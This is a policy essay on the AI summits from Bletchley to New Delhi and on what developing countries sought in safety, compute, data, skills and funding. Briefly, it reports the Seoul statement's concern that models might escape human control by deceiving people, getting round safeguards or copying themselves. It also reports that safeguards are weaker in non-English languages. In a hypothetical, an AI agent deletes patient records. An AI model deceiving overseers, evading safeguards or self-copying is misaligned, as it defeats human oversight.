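Weak defences also increase the danger from cyber attacks. A ministry that can afford competent security staff can block many of them, but a rural hospital that can't is probably in much greater danger, even from familiar kinds of attack.

Someone who puts access first could reply that the best protection is therefore more laboratories, clinics and cyber response teams, all of which would count as capacity building. This seems right for most attacks. But these defences help much less against a fast-spreading engineered pathogen or an AI system that its developers can't control, because they matter only after the failure has happened elsewhere.

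Supporters of the safety agenda also point out that poorer countries have few ways outside the summits to influence the companies that build frontier models. Most can't threaten to close a large market or cut off chip supplies. At a summit, their ministers can at least put their case to governments that have that power.

Some policymakers in rich countries would prefer to talk among themselves. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* argues for wider participation, but first sets out their reasons: small, similar groups agree faster, and only the few countries that produce the technology may need to coordinate. Encode Justice (2025), a youth campaign group, counters that companies could exploit differences between countries' rules if governments left the Global South out, and that states are more likely to see an agreement as fair if they helped to make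 it.

So far, the summits have given developing countries little of this influence in practice. At Bletchley, the heads of AI companies discussed testing with a group of governments that included no developing countries.

### Four claims about influence over frontier AI

Abungu, Malonza and Adan wrote their paper for the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, about a month after Bletchley. They reject the assumption that countries outside the United States, China and Europe can play only a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe. They focus on "highly capable AI", meaning systems that outperform the best humans at high-level tasks, can plan, and understand their own strategic position. They make four claims about how the Global South could affect the safety of such systems. Their case is considerably stronger because they count Singapore as part of the Global South.

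Developers could train dangerous models in developing countries. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme by 2023, and its best one ranked 75th in the world. Companies can also rent computing power through the cloud, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than one gigawatt of data centre capacity in India over ten years. American companies had so far tended to train close to home (OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa), but Abungu and colleagues argue that distance matters less for training than for serving users, because training does not require constant exchanges of data with them. Countries that want to keep their citizens' data at home might also insist on local training.

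They propose that host governments make operators report large training runs and check who their customers are. Anyone using a state supercomputer would have to pause if a model showed both dangerous capabilities and signs of misalignment (pursuing goals that conflict with human values). For data centres that American companies use, they suggest random inspections, heavy penalties for failing to report, and cooperation with American or international regulators.

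The claim now looks stronger for India, where technology companies have since promised much larger investments. But developing countries compete for data centres, so if India demanded inspections and Indonesia did not, a company might build in Indonesia. Reporting rules would be easier to keep if several countries hosting data centres adopted them together, and a summit would be a natural place to arrange that.

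**Workers in poorer countries help to train AI models.** They do much of the work of comparing a model's answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make the model more helpful and less harmful. Sama, an American firm that labelled data for OpenAI, reportedly paid Kenyan workers about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments could require higher wages and psychological support, and tax the industry more, which would raise the cost of building highly capable AI. They recognise that a poor country might not want to tax its own employers, and suggest that donors could encourage it to do so through conditions on aid and loans.

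This is the weakest of the four claims. Better pay and support for the workers would be good in themselves, but the plan could make models less safe because human feedback is one of the methods used to make them safer. Companies could pay the higher price, move the work to another country or replace people with AI feedback, which researchers were already developing. Abungu and colleagues concede that the leading companies may be rich enough to absorb the cost. Using aid conditions to make Kenya tax Kenyan jobs would also be a poor way to win its support for frontier safety.

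**Developers there could modify open models.** Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, needs far less computing power than building a model from scratch. The paper's examples include Vicuna, a chatbot made by fine-tuning one of Meta's models on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated its answers at 92% of ChatGPT's quality. More careful tests found that such imitations often copied a stronger model's style better than its knowledge, though larger and richer training data could produce real improvements.

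Abungu and colleagues would require developers who fine-tune the most advanced models to assess the risks and report problems to a government agency. If the assessment showed severe risk, the developer would need approval to release the model. They accept that most governments in the Global South lack an agency with the resources to do this, but think India and Singapore could run one, as they do for tax.

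The evidence of technical ability also comes mostly from Singapore and India. Singapore ranked third on a 2023 index of national AI capacity, and India ranked second for talent. South Africa was 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya 62nd. The claim is therefore strong for India, but it gives little indication of what Rwanda or Bolivia could do.

**Governments of developing countries can shape international rules.** Abungu and colleagues take their examples mainly from medicine and climate change. In June 2001, the World Trade Organization's African Group and 17 other developing countries asked for an interpretation of patent rules that would protect public health. That November, the organisation's members confirmed that governments could license another company to make a patented medicine without the owner's consent. A 2003 decision let countries without suitable factories import such medicines. At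 the Paris climate conference in 2015, India led a successful push for the agreement to put heavier responsibilities on developed countries.

In both cases, the developing countries agreed on a simple story and kept repeating it. The stories were that health should come before patents, and that countries which had done less to cause climate change should have room to grow. Abungu and colleagues warn that a story can also weaken safety, because if governments in the Global South come to see highly capable AI as essential for development, they may support looser international rules and relax their own data and labour laws. They recommend including these governments in talks from the start and training their decision-makers to understand what AI can do and how it could go wrong.

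The precedents from medicine and climate talks are impressive, but they come from organisations with fixed membership and formal negotiations, where rich countries needed poorer ones to agree. A summit host can publish its declaration without the agreement of Kenya or Brazil. The precedents are therefore a better reason to form coalitions than to expect much from the summits as they are now organised.

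### How the four texts treat severe risk

The ministers in Seoul agreed the most specific wording on severe risks, and eight developing countries endorsed it. Many more developing countries endorsed each of the two later texts, which contain much less about severe risks.

| Text | Developing countries endorsing | Severe risks it names | Main follow-up on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 8 | Catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, with special concern about cyber security and biotechnology | Shared scientific evidence and risk-based national policies |
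| Seoul (ministers) | 8 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit |
| Paris | 15 | None | More work on transparency and the integrity of information |
| New Delhi | 35 | None | A voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |

Six of the ten paragraphs in the UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration mention the frontier of AI. The signatories wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not describe in any detail how it might happen.

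Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit went further, although their statement gave safety a smaller share of the text. Four of its 19 numbered paragraphs cover severe risks. The ministers considered models that might help non-state actors develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They also described how a model might escape human control, such as by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying itself without permission. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the planned thresholds as the summit's main result.

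The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The risk they promised to keep addressing was to the integrity of information.

The New Delhi Declaration has about 100 words under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear anywhere in the copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade. The signatories noted only that understanding "potential security aspects" remained important, and they favoured "industry-led voluntary measures". At Bletchley, several participants had suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Aletihad (2026), an Emirati newspaper, called the New Delhi wording cautious, given fears that ranged from surveillance to devastating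 new pathogens. Daily Sabah (2026) ran the headline *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*.

India had settled this passage before the delegations arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials sent to EU members on 10 February, has exactly the same security paragraph as the final version. The rest of the draft received only minor grammar and spelling changes. A minister who raised biological weapons or loss of control in New Delhi could therefore no longer affect the text. The draft does not show who wrote the passage or whether anyone objected to an earlier version.

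A short declaration leaves out some of what governments think about a risk. The second International AI Safety Report covered severe risks in detail, but it made no policy recommendations, so it could not replace an agreement among governments on what to do.

### Whether the two agendas really compete

Participants at Bletchley agreed that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms were "not mutually exclusive", according to the UK government's summary. Many wanted governments to tackle both at once. They did not say which a ministry should choose if it had only enough staff for one.

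The Seoul ministerial statement is better evidence that one text can cover both severe risks and access. It has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The ministers were fairly specific about weapons and still covered education and developing countries' access to research. The New Delhi Declaration has no paragraph on severe risks, though it is short enough that India could have added one and kept everything else.

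The two agendas compete for people and money more than for space in a declaration. A government with two AI specialists has to decide whether they will spend the month on model evaluations or on a plan for schools. Money a donor spends on one agenda is not available for the other. These limits are tightest in poor countries, so Britain can say it will do both more easily than The Gambia can.

Some policies that reduce severe risks would also limit access or near-term benefits. Restrictions on releasing powerful models could reduce misuse, but they would deprive local developers of useful free tools. Inspections would make a data centre safer but might make it less attractive to investors. Governments have to decide case by case. A developing country could reasonably accept inspections but oppose limits on open models.

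Testing in more languages serves both agendas. The government institutes' joint tests found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. A model that is easier to trick in Kiswahili is a problem for a Kenyan family facing fraud, and it could also help someone in another country get dangerous instructions. The voluntary commitment on such testing made at New Delhi covers datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages, Global Government Forum reported. Segun and colleagues propose an early-warning system for Africa, with tests in more than 25 African languages.

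Incident reporting could work in a similar way. If a hospital in Peru reports that an AI agent has deleted patient records, the report helps other local hospitals and may alert the developer to a fault that matters everywhere. Most developing countries would have little reason to join a reporting system that covered only catastrophes, because they would rarely have anything to report. If it also covered fraud, election interference and failures in public services, it would be useful to them every month, and their officials would already know whom to call in a serious emergency.

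Cyber defence is probably the easiest place to start. Many African countries already have computer incident response teams, although Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute on the continent. With extra staff and training, these teams could handle AI-assisted attacks long before their governments could afford to test frontier models.

Computing power is also relevant to both safety and access. Some participants at Bletchley ranked access to data and compute among the most important conditions for AI safety. A university that can run a large model can use it for research and check it for dangerous behaviour.

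### Who moved the agenda away from safety

The agenda began to widen in meetings where developing countries had little or no power. At Seoul, a declaration that no developing country signed added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals of the series. France then organised its summit around five themes, only one of which, trust, was mainly about safety. The summit's working groups started in June 2024, seven months before France announced India as co-chair. France wanted to attract investment, and a meeting about opportunities suited that aim better than one about catastrophes.

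People often associate the change with the American vice president, JD Vance, who said in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He had come to talk about opportunity, and he said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Adamson and Madhani (2025) described his warning against "excessive regulation" as a rebuke to European efforts to limit AI's risks.

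But Vance spoke on the last day, when the Paris text was already finished, and the United States did not sign it. France had chosen its themes before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Alanoca and Okolo fairly describe the mood around the Paris summit when they recall "deregulatory fever" and "anti-safety narratives", but that mood does not explain why the French plan had given safety a smaller place months earlier.

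American influence is a better explanation for New Delhi, where India wanted the United States to endorse the declaration. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said there that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, Aletihad reported. India and the United States also signed a bilateral statement promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes that American officials promoted exports of chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build "sovereign" capabilities. Kratsios also announced World Bank funding to help countries buy AI systems, according to NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. The United States hoped to sell AI to developing countries, so it had an obvious interest in a summit about adoption.

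India still bears much of the responsibility for the summits' move away from safety. It was the host, it wanted investment and voluntary rules for its own reasons, and it circulated a text that left out severe risks altogether. In Paris, Modi had shown little interest in superintelligence, so India probably did not need much American persuasion.

No other developing country is known to have asked India or France to remove the detailed wording on severe risks. Eight developing countries had backed that wording in Seoul, and the African Union's AI strategy calls for Africa to take part in debates on existential risk. Developing countries had wanted more attention to access, inequality and present harms, which did not require dropping severe risks.

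Developing countries put up little resistance to the omission of severe risks from the New Delhi declaration. Thirty-five of them endorsed it, and Brazil's known objections were about the United Nations and the power of technology companies. This fits the warning by Abungu and colleagues that enthusiasm for AI-led development could lead governments to accept weaker rules. The endorsements could equally reflect courtesy to India, seeing the draft late or a belief that the text hardly mattered. Rich countries, which had far more staff to read the draft, also endorsed the declaration. They included all 27 EU members and Britain, which had started the summit series to deal with the risks it left out.

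## Demands for compute, data and capacity building

At the summits and in regional texts, developing countries have asked for compute, data in their own languages, and help training the people who build, use and regulate AI. According to the South Centre, the UN Secretary-General has argued that every country needs a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" in skills, compute, data and models. These demands are linked, because a university without trained staff could not use its chips, and an engineer without compute has a good reason to emigrate.

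### Where the compute is

The United States has almost half of the world's data centres, according to 2025 figures in Okolo and Raji. That count gives a small server hall the same weight as a site with tens of thousands of AI chips, so it probably understates how concentrated AI compute is. India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of global data centre capacity, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the Carnegie Endowment's Indian centre.

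Researchers projected in 2024 that training a leading model would cost $1 billion by 2027. Most developing countries need far less. A university that wants to adapt an open model to Hausa, or test how well it answers medical questions in Quechua, might manage with a few dozen chips for a few weeks. But even renting chips over the internet requires a good connection, and Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries are online. The figure is 37% in Africa and 67% worldwide.

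Governments have mostly asked for shared facilities or cheaper access. In Santiago, Latin American ministers called for shared computing infrastructure, and in Kigali, African governments promised regional data centres. India has gone further than either group, though only for its own users.

### How India's pooled scheme works

The IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme approved in March 2024, relies mostly on chips owned by private companies. The companies bid to supply time on GPUs in their own data centres, and the lowest bid for each type of chip becomes the reference price. Users apply to the government for a subsidy. It covers 40% of the cost for most work and the full cost for teams building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others can adapt, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

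| Feature | Figure |
|---|---|
| Budget of the whole mission | 103.7 billion rupees over five years (about $1.1 billion) |
| Chips in the pool | 38,231 in March 2026, with 10,000 more planned in the latest bidding round |
| Average bid by suppliers | About 115 rupees per chip per hour |
| Price to users | About 65 rupees ($0.70) |
| Market rate quoted by the IT minister | $2.50 to $3 |
| Who can apply | Start-ups, researchers, educational institutions, government bodies |
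| Approved by August 2026 | 237 projects, with 9.3 million chip-hours |

The minister's comparison comes from Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. Taking 40% off the average bid gives about 70 rupees an hour, close to the 65 that the Press Information Bureau now advertises. A start-up renting eight chips for 30 days (5,760 chip-hours) would pay about $4,000 at the official price, compared with $14,000 to $17,000 at the minister's market rate. The most popular chips cost more than the average, with suppliers bidding around 140 rupees an hour for Nvidia's H100.

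The scheme's first target was 10,000 chips, according to Business Standard, and it had nearly four times as many within two years. But the official totals count chips that companies have agreed to supply. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reported in mid-2025 that two of the ten suppliers from the first round had not yet deployed any. At the New Delhi summit, India set a target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. In November, Digital India's website still gave the total as just over 38,000, and the latest bidding round would bring it to less than half the target.

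Government bodies had 78 of the first 190 projects, and start-ups and small firms had 46, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). By August there were 237 projects, according to a reply in parliament reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). They were granted an average of about 39,000 chip-hours each, enough to run eight chips for nearly seven months. Together, the projects would keep the whole pool of chips busy for only about ten days. But the total may leave out the teams building foundation models, which need the most time, so it doesn't show how much of the pool is in use.

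Still, demand has been weaker than the government expected. A senior official said in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). To keep suppliers profitable, the government agreed to let them sell time to customers anywhere in the world. In the latest round, the government will also buy five years of chip time and hand it out as applications arrive. If the purchase covers every hour on 10,000 chips, it comes to 438 million chip-hours, almost fifty times what the 237 projects received. At the earlier average bid, it would cost about half of the mission's original budget.

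Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI companies were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both reports could be true, since some companies may need newer chips than the pool offers, want to own their hardware, or find the application process too slow. A government that copies the scheme should find out what local users would do with the chips before it signs long contracts for them.

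A researcher in Nepal or Kenya may now be able to rent one of these chips, but only at a commercial rate. Once India has paid for five years of chip time, it could give idle hours to universities in poorer countries at almost no extra cost. This would be more useful to them than another declaration about access.

### Power, chip supply and export rules

Cheap chips are of little use without reliable electricity. India's data centre capacity quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, to about 1.5 gigawatts, and Singh and colleagues cite a projection of 9 gigawatts by 2030. That would raise data centres' share of national electricity use from under 1% to about 3%. India's grid loses over 16% of the electricity generated, compared with 6–8% worldwide. When the supply fails, operators run diesel generators, which pollute and add to costs. Many African grids are less reliable than India's, so a government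 there might need to build a power plant before it could use many chips.

Water is another constraint, because most Indian data centres are in cities that are already short of it. Estimates of how much they use are shaky. Singh and colleagues put consumption at 25.5 million litres a year per megawatt and 150 billion litres in total for 2025, but at that rate 1.5 gigawatts of capacity would use only about 38 billion. Their complaint about regulation does not depend on the exact figure. Developers in India can build data centres without a full environmental impact assessment, and the government's efficiency guidelines are only advisory.

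Digital India acknowledges that most GPUs come from a single country, so public funding for chips may not secure their supply. The United States could also bring back export limits like those it withdrew in May 2025.

Konark Bhandari, one of the Carnegie essayists, thinks India should respond by making itself hard to replace in part of the supply chain, for instance by testing and packaging the ordinary processors that AI data centres also need. This is reasonable for a country that has committed $10 billion to semiconductors, but Bolivia or Senegal could not do the same, so their security depends more on being able to switch suppliers.

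Several countries could also share the cost of a common facility. In an essay, Tejas Bharadwaj suggests that Switzerland use the Geneva summit to discuss an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. The institution would audit AI models independently and give developing countries access to evaluation tools. Members would have difficulty deciding who gets to use the machines first. If priority went to those who paid most, poorer members would still lack adequate access to computing power.

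### Languages and the ownership of data

Seven languages dominate what people publish online, according to CODI (2026), a coalition that promotes access to the internet in more languages. Large language models learn mostly from online text and centre even more heavily on English and Chinese. CODI has joined a commitment, convened by the Gates Foundation, in which more than 40 organisations aim to help 3.4 billion people use AI in their own language within five years.

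Collecting more text only partly solves the problem. Charukeshi Bhatt, writing in the Carnegie collection, describes research in Africa in which people found AI's version of their language alien, because the training text came largely from laws and government documents. Other languages have several writing systems or none. A model trained on too little everyday speech can still answer fluently, but it fills the gaps with patterns from other languages, and a user such as a farmer asking about a crop disease would have no easy way to notice.

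Bhatt proposes paying speakers, teachers and local experts to record how people actually talk, and to keep recording as the language changes. India's Bhashini programme and Africa's Masakhane project already build data sets with native speakers. In June 2026 Bhashini signed an agreement to work with Kathmandu University on language AI (Indiablooms, *India, Nepal partner on language AI, digital public infrastructure under new MoU*, 2026). The agreement is modest, but it has a named partner on each side, which most summit commitments lack. Steady funding is the weak point of all such projects, because a donor can pay for one round of recordings and then lose interest.

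Success also raises the question of who profits. If a community publishes its recordings freely, local students can use them, but so can a foreign company with thousands of times more compute, which may then sell the result back to the community. Lula made a similar complaint in New Delhi. Keeping the data closed prevents this, but it also shuts out local start-ups and makes it less likely that any good model will learn the language. A licence could sensibly be free for universities and small local firms but require a fee from large companies. Enforcing it would be hard, because outsiders can rarely tell what a company used to train its model.

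Data exchanges are another way to handle the problem. In the simplest kind, a government runs a public library of data. India's AIKosh platform had 7,541 data sets and 273 models in February 2026. Its 11,000 registered users had made about 26,000 downloads by December 2025, or roughly three per item, so most of the collection probably gets little use.

Hospital records and bank transactions are too sensitive to put in a public data library. India has a framework for sharing such data, called the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, and in October 2026 its IT ministry published a handbook on using it for AI training (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026). In systems of this kind, the developer's model trains on the records inside a protected computing environment, and the developer never receives a copy. A hospital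 can then set terms and withdraw, but it needs capable technical staff to do so, and many clinics in poorer countries still keep their records on paper.

Nishant Sahdev argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) that India should spend more on data and less on chips. He cites an estimate that compute subsidies take over 40% of the budget of India's AI mission. He reasons that chips lose their value within a few years and large companies compete to make computing cheaper, but nobody else will record India's dialects.

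Falling costs support his argument. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. But a start-up that can't get chips this year gains little from the prospect of cheaper ones later. His argument is stronger for countries smaller than India, because a good data set in Wolof or Nepali would cost much less than a data centre and keep its value longer.

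### Skills, regulators and emigration

The shortage of skills begins long before university. Okolo and Raji report that an estimated 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Many of the top universities offering AI degrees are in the United States and Britain. Universities in developing countries have added AI courses, but often lack the computers or specialised teachers needed for advanced work.

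Many of those who do qualify then leave. Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, but this covers researchers from all countries and doesn't measure the loss from poorer countries. Companies in rich countries can offer higher pay and better equipment, so a scholarship programme alone may just prepare more people to go. Emigrants also benefit their home countries by sending money back, and some return with experience they could not have gained at home. Bangalore, Lagos, Jakarta and São Paulo have started to attract AI companies, which gives specialists more reason to stay.

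Training is therefore more likely to last if it comes with equipment and a job. The UN Development Programme and the GSMA, the association of mobile network operators, signed a partnership on African AI in October 2026. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the partnership's stated priority is compute access. India has approved 58 AI centres of excellence across its states. Most developing countries could afford one or two, which is an argument for regional centres.

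Governments also need staff who understand AI. A regulator has to judge whether a bank's lending model discriminates, and a health ministry has to know what to demand in a contract with an AI supplier. Even a short course could help an official ask for results from tests in the local language before paying. Keeping trained officials is harder, because they can usually earn more at a bank or an AI supplier.

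The International Telecommunication Union has started the AI for Good Lab, aimed partly at this gap, with ten pilot countries from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Gulf, including India. *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that participants at a workshop in New Delhi in October discussed a "sandbox", a controlled setting in which officials can check that a system is fair, robust and safe before using it widely. The UN General Assembly has also passed resolutions on capacity building.

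### From "welcome" to "take note"

All four summit texts contain something on development. The passages became longer, but the promises did not become firmer.

| Text | What it offers | What the signatories do | Names developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Policies that could help with capacity building | Welcome them | Yes |
| Seoul (ministers) | More cooperation in research and talent development | Recognise the need | Yes |
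| Paris | Help with capacity building, and a platform for public interest AI | Stress the urgency and announce the platform | Yes |
| New Delhi | A charter on access and two shared collections of resources | Take note of the charter and one collection, and recognise the other | No |

The first two texts did not specify who would provide any of this. The Paris text was the most concrete of the four, because it announced a new platform to support projects on data, compute and talent, and named the countries and organisations behind it.

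The New Delhi Declaration is almost entirely about development, but the words "compute" and "data" do not appear in the copy published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. The signatories referred instead to "AI resources" that would help "all countries". They took note of something six times, which does not imply approval. They described themselves as "committed" only once, to "advancing our shared aspirations".

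The wording on skills is more detailed. The signatories said that fulfilling AI's promise requires AI literacy, vocational training and training for public officials. But here too they only took note of guiding principles and a handbook, and no country promised to provide any training.

A promise to share chips would have immediately raised questions about cost and export controls, and some of the countries with the most chips would probably have refused to sign. But without such a promise, a ministry in Dhaka or Maputo could not use the declaration to claim anything from anyone.

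### What the New Delhi platforms had delivered

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a voluntary framework for promoting access to basic AI resources and supporting local innovation. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and organisations endorsed it separately from the declaration, so at least 67 of the declaration's 92 endorsers did not. Harvard's Ash Center describes the charter as endorsed by signatories to the declaration, which could easily be misread to mean all of them.

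The Ash Center points out that nobody in New Delhi defined "diffusion". It could mean the number of people using AI tools, the number of local businesses building on them, or the share of the economy they reach. A country could do well on one measure and badly on another, for example if millions of its citizens used a free foreign chatbot while no local company earned anything from AI. Without an agreed measure, nobody can judge whether a government has met the charter's aims.

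The Global AI Impact Commons is an online collection of AI projects that have already worked somewhere. Each entry uses a standard format to list a project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. According to the entry, the tool needs modest resources and suits countries with a similar legal tradition. Courts in Africa are now piloting it.

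It is not clear whether the collection led to the African pilots or any other adoption. Singh and colleagues describe it favourably and work at an institution that contributed to it, but they acknowledge that someone has to check new entries and update old ones, and that the collection has no permanent institution or secure funding. They also suggest adding failed projects, which would be useful because a ministry choosing software needs to know what went wrong elsewhere, and the companies selling it are unlikely to volunteer that.

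The Trusted AI Commons gathers tools, benchmarks and good practice for testing AI systems. The summit's working group had proposed it as an "AI Safety Commons" with a focus on testing and deployment in the Global South, but the declaration changes the name and omits that focus. The Commons came with a framework document and a guidance note. A small regulator could save months by borrowing a test, if the test worked in its languages, but it would still need compute to run the test and someone to interpret the results.

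By late 2026, the three initiatives had produced documents and a library of examples, but none included a supply of compute. The cooperation that did have named partners, such as the language agreement with Nepal and the ITU's pilot countries, came through bilateral deals and UN agencies and did not need the summit's platforms.

### Adoption first, or infrastructure first

Some economists doubt that poor countries should be buying AI infrastructure at all. Grigorian (2026) points out in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that many developing countries already have high public debt, and that governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly. He recommends better governance and conditions that let businesses use existing AI productively. The Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) argues that,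 historically, most of the long-term economic gain from general-purpose technologies has come from spreading them rather than from frontier research.

India's trouble finding users for its subsidised chip time gives this view some support. If a country with so many software engineers has more than its users want, a country with a few hundred AI specialists could easily waste a large purchase of chips. Money spent on electricity, internet access and schools, unlike money spent on GPUs, would also pay off if AI mattered less than expected.

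Critics of relying on foreign AI point to problems that don't appear in a budget. Okolo and Raji argue that systems built for Western conditions often work badly elsewhere, and that foreign companies come to dominate local markets at the expense of local firms. A supplier can also raise its prices or withdraw a service once a tax office or hospital depends on it. Bhandari adds that bargaining terms may get worse as frontier AI grows, so a country that waits could pay more and still end up in a weaker position.

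Owning chips only partly reduces a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. India's compute pool relies on foreign hardware, which the country will have to replace in a few years. Installed chips do keep working if relations with the supplier's government worsen, whereas a foreign cloud company can close an account overnight. That protection is worth paying for in a few essential services, but it doesn't justify a national data centre in every country.

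For most of the countries at these summits, the economists are probably right about the order of spending. A government can rent compute from more than one supplier, use open models that it could move elsewhere, and write contracts that let it take its data when it leaves. These measures reduce dependence and cost far less than a data centre. Local data and trained officials should also come early, since adoption works badly without them and no foreign company is likely to provide them without being asked. Larger purchases make more sense once local users want more chips than they can rent, or when neighbouring countries agree to share the cost.

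## Money pledged for developing countries

At Bletchley, the British government announced £80 million in grants for AI in Africa and other poor regions. In Paris, funders launched a nonprofit with $400 million for public interest AI anywhere in the world. The headline figure in New Delhi, $250 billion, was for commercial investment in India. Published payments linked to Bletchley and Paris come to about $13 million, not counting whatever the Gates Foundation and other funders spent separately.

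### How much of the Bletchley money was new

The £80 million ($100 million) was to come from Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and partners in Africa over five years, with priority for sub-Saharan Africa. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) lists goals that include at least eight AI labs at African universities, sound AI rules in at least ten countries, and AI that works for the speakers of 46 African languages. Executives from Google and Microsoft welcomed the plan but did not name a sum that their companies would contribute.

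Britain promised £38 million. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in poorer countries, would contribute £20.5 million and the Gates Foundation £24.7 million, according to Mlanjira's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development in world's poorest countries*. These three shares already add up to £83.2 million, so the announced total seems to include no American money. The American aid agency, USAID, said only that it looked forward to working with the others.

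The Star (2023), a Kenyan newspaper, had already reported the same $30 million from Gates on 10 October, three weeks before the summit, so the money was not new.

Most of the Canadian money was probably old too. According to IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023), the centre was putting CAD11.2 million (about £7 million) into its new partnership with Britain, bringing its total funding for AI research in developing countries to more than CAD45 million. About CAD34 million must therefore have come from its other programmes, very close to the Canadian-dollar value of £20.5 million. If so, only about £45 million of the £80 million was new, even assuming all of Britain's share was.

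An African minister who read about an £80 million "boost" could reasonably have expected all of it to be new money. Announcing old and new money together still has some use, since funders that plan jointly are less likely to pay twice for the same data set.

### No sum in Seoul, and the first year of spending

The ministers in Seoul promised no money. The next money after Bletchley came from outside the AI summit series. A month after Seoul, at the G7 summit of rich countries in Italy, Britain and Canada extended their AI for Development (AI4D) partnership to poorer countries in Asia. Britain added CAD34.7 million and IDRC added CAD6.9 million, according to IDRC's *Combatting inequality with safe, responsible AI in the Indo-Pacific region*.

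AI4D's website lists British contributions of £38 million in 2023 and £20 million in 2024, a total of £58 million. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) approved a budget of £53 million. It is unclear what happened to the other £5 million, which may have gone through another budget or never been approved.

The current phase of AI4D runs from April 2024 to March 2029. By April 2025 Britain had paid out £6.46 million, or 12% of its budget for the programme, according to FCDO's annual review, *AI for Development* (2025). Including Canada's share, spending came to £7.5 million. A slow first year is normal for a research programme, because universities have to apply, pass financial checks and hire people. But Britain would now have to pay about £11.6 million a year, nearly twice its first-year spending, to use the rest by March 2029.

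Almost all of this is grant money. In the first year, 86% of the British budget went to research and dissemination, about 5% to delivery costs and 9% to indirect costs.

The programme listed 12 university labs in 11 African countries. Britain helped to fund ten of them. Eight of those had opened, the number the government had promised at Bletchley, but the two in Nigeria and Ethiopia had not yet done so. Of the programme's 34 projects, 15 continued from an earlier phase that Canada and Sweden had started in 2020. The programme supported 19 graduate students, and its researchers produced six data sets. Its tools reached about 1,100 people, all through projects from the earlier phase.

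AI4D's influence on policy may prove more important. Researchers with AI4D grants contributed to national AI strategies in Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, and to the African Union's strategy. The African Union adopted its strategy only three months after the programme's current phase began, so the earlier phase probably deserves much of the credit. FCDO rated the programme A+, but the officials who run it led the review.

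Universities could evidently receive money even if their government had not attended a summit. Eight of the 11 countries with labs had not attended Bletchley, and two of them, Mali and Burkina Faso, got labs without sending anyone to a summit. The other three, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, had attended Bletchley, and their ministers praised the programme in the British announcement.

Developing countries have less say over the budget. The programme's highest governing body consists of one senior official from FCDO and one from IDRC. African institutions run the labs and policy centres and can shape the research, but the two donors approve the plans and budgets. Donors' politics can also affect who gets a grant. New Canadian rules bar research funding for people affiliated with certain listed organisations, and IDRC was studying how many researchers in Asia the rules would exclude.

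FCDO warned that a sudden inflow of money for computing and African languages could overwhelm the small number of African institutions able to manage it. IDRC was considering channelling some of the money through larger intermediaries. This would speed up spending but put another organisation, with its own overheads and priorities, between the funder and the lab.

### What the aid cuts changed

The United States was the first funder to drop out. IDRC named USAID as a member of the funders' group in 2023, and USAID later helped pay for an AI4D computing project. The Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025, and FCDO's April 2025 review already described its involvement as "previous". The United States had never published a sum for the Bletchley collaboration, so nobody knows how much funding the collaboration lost.

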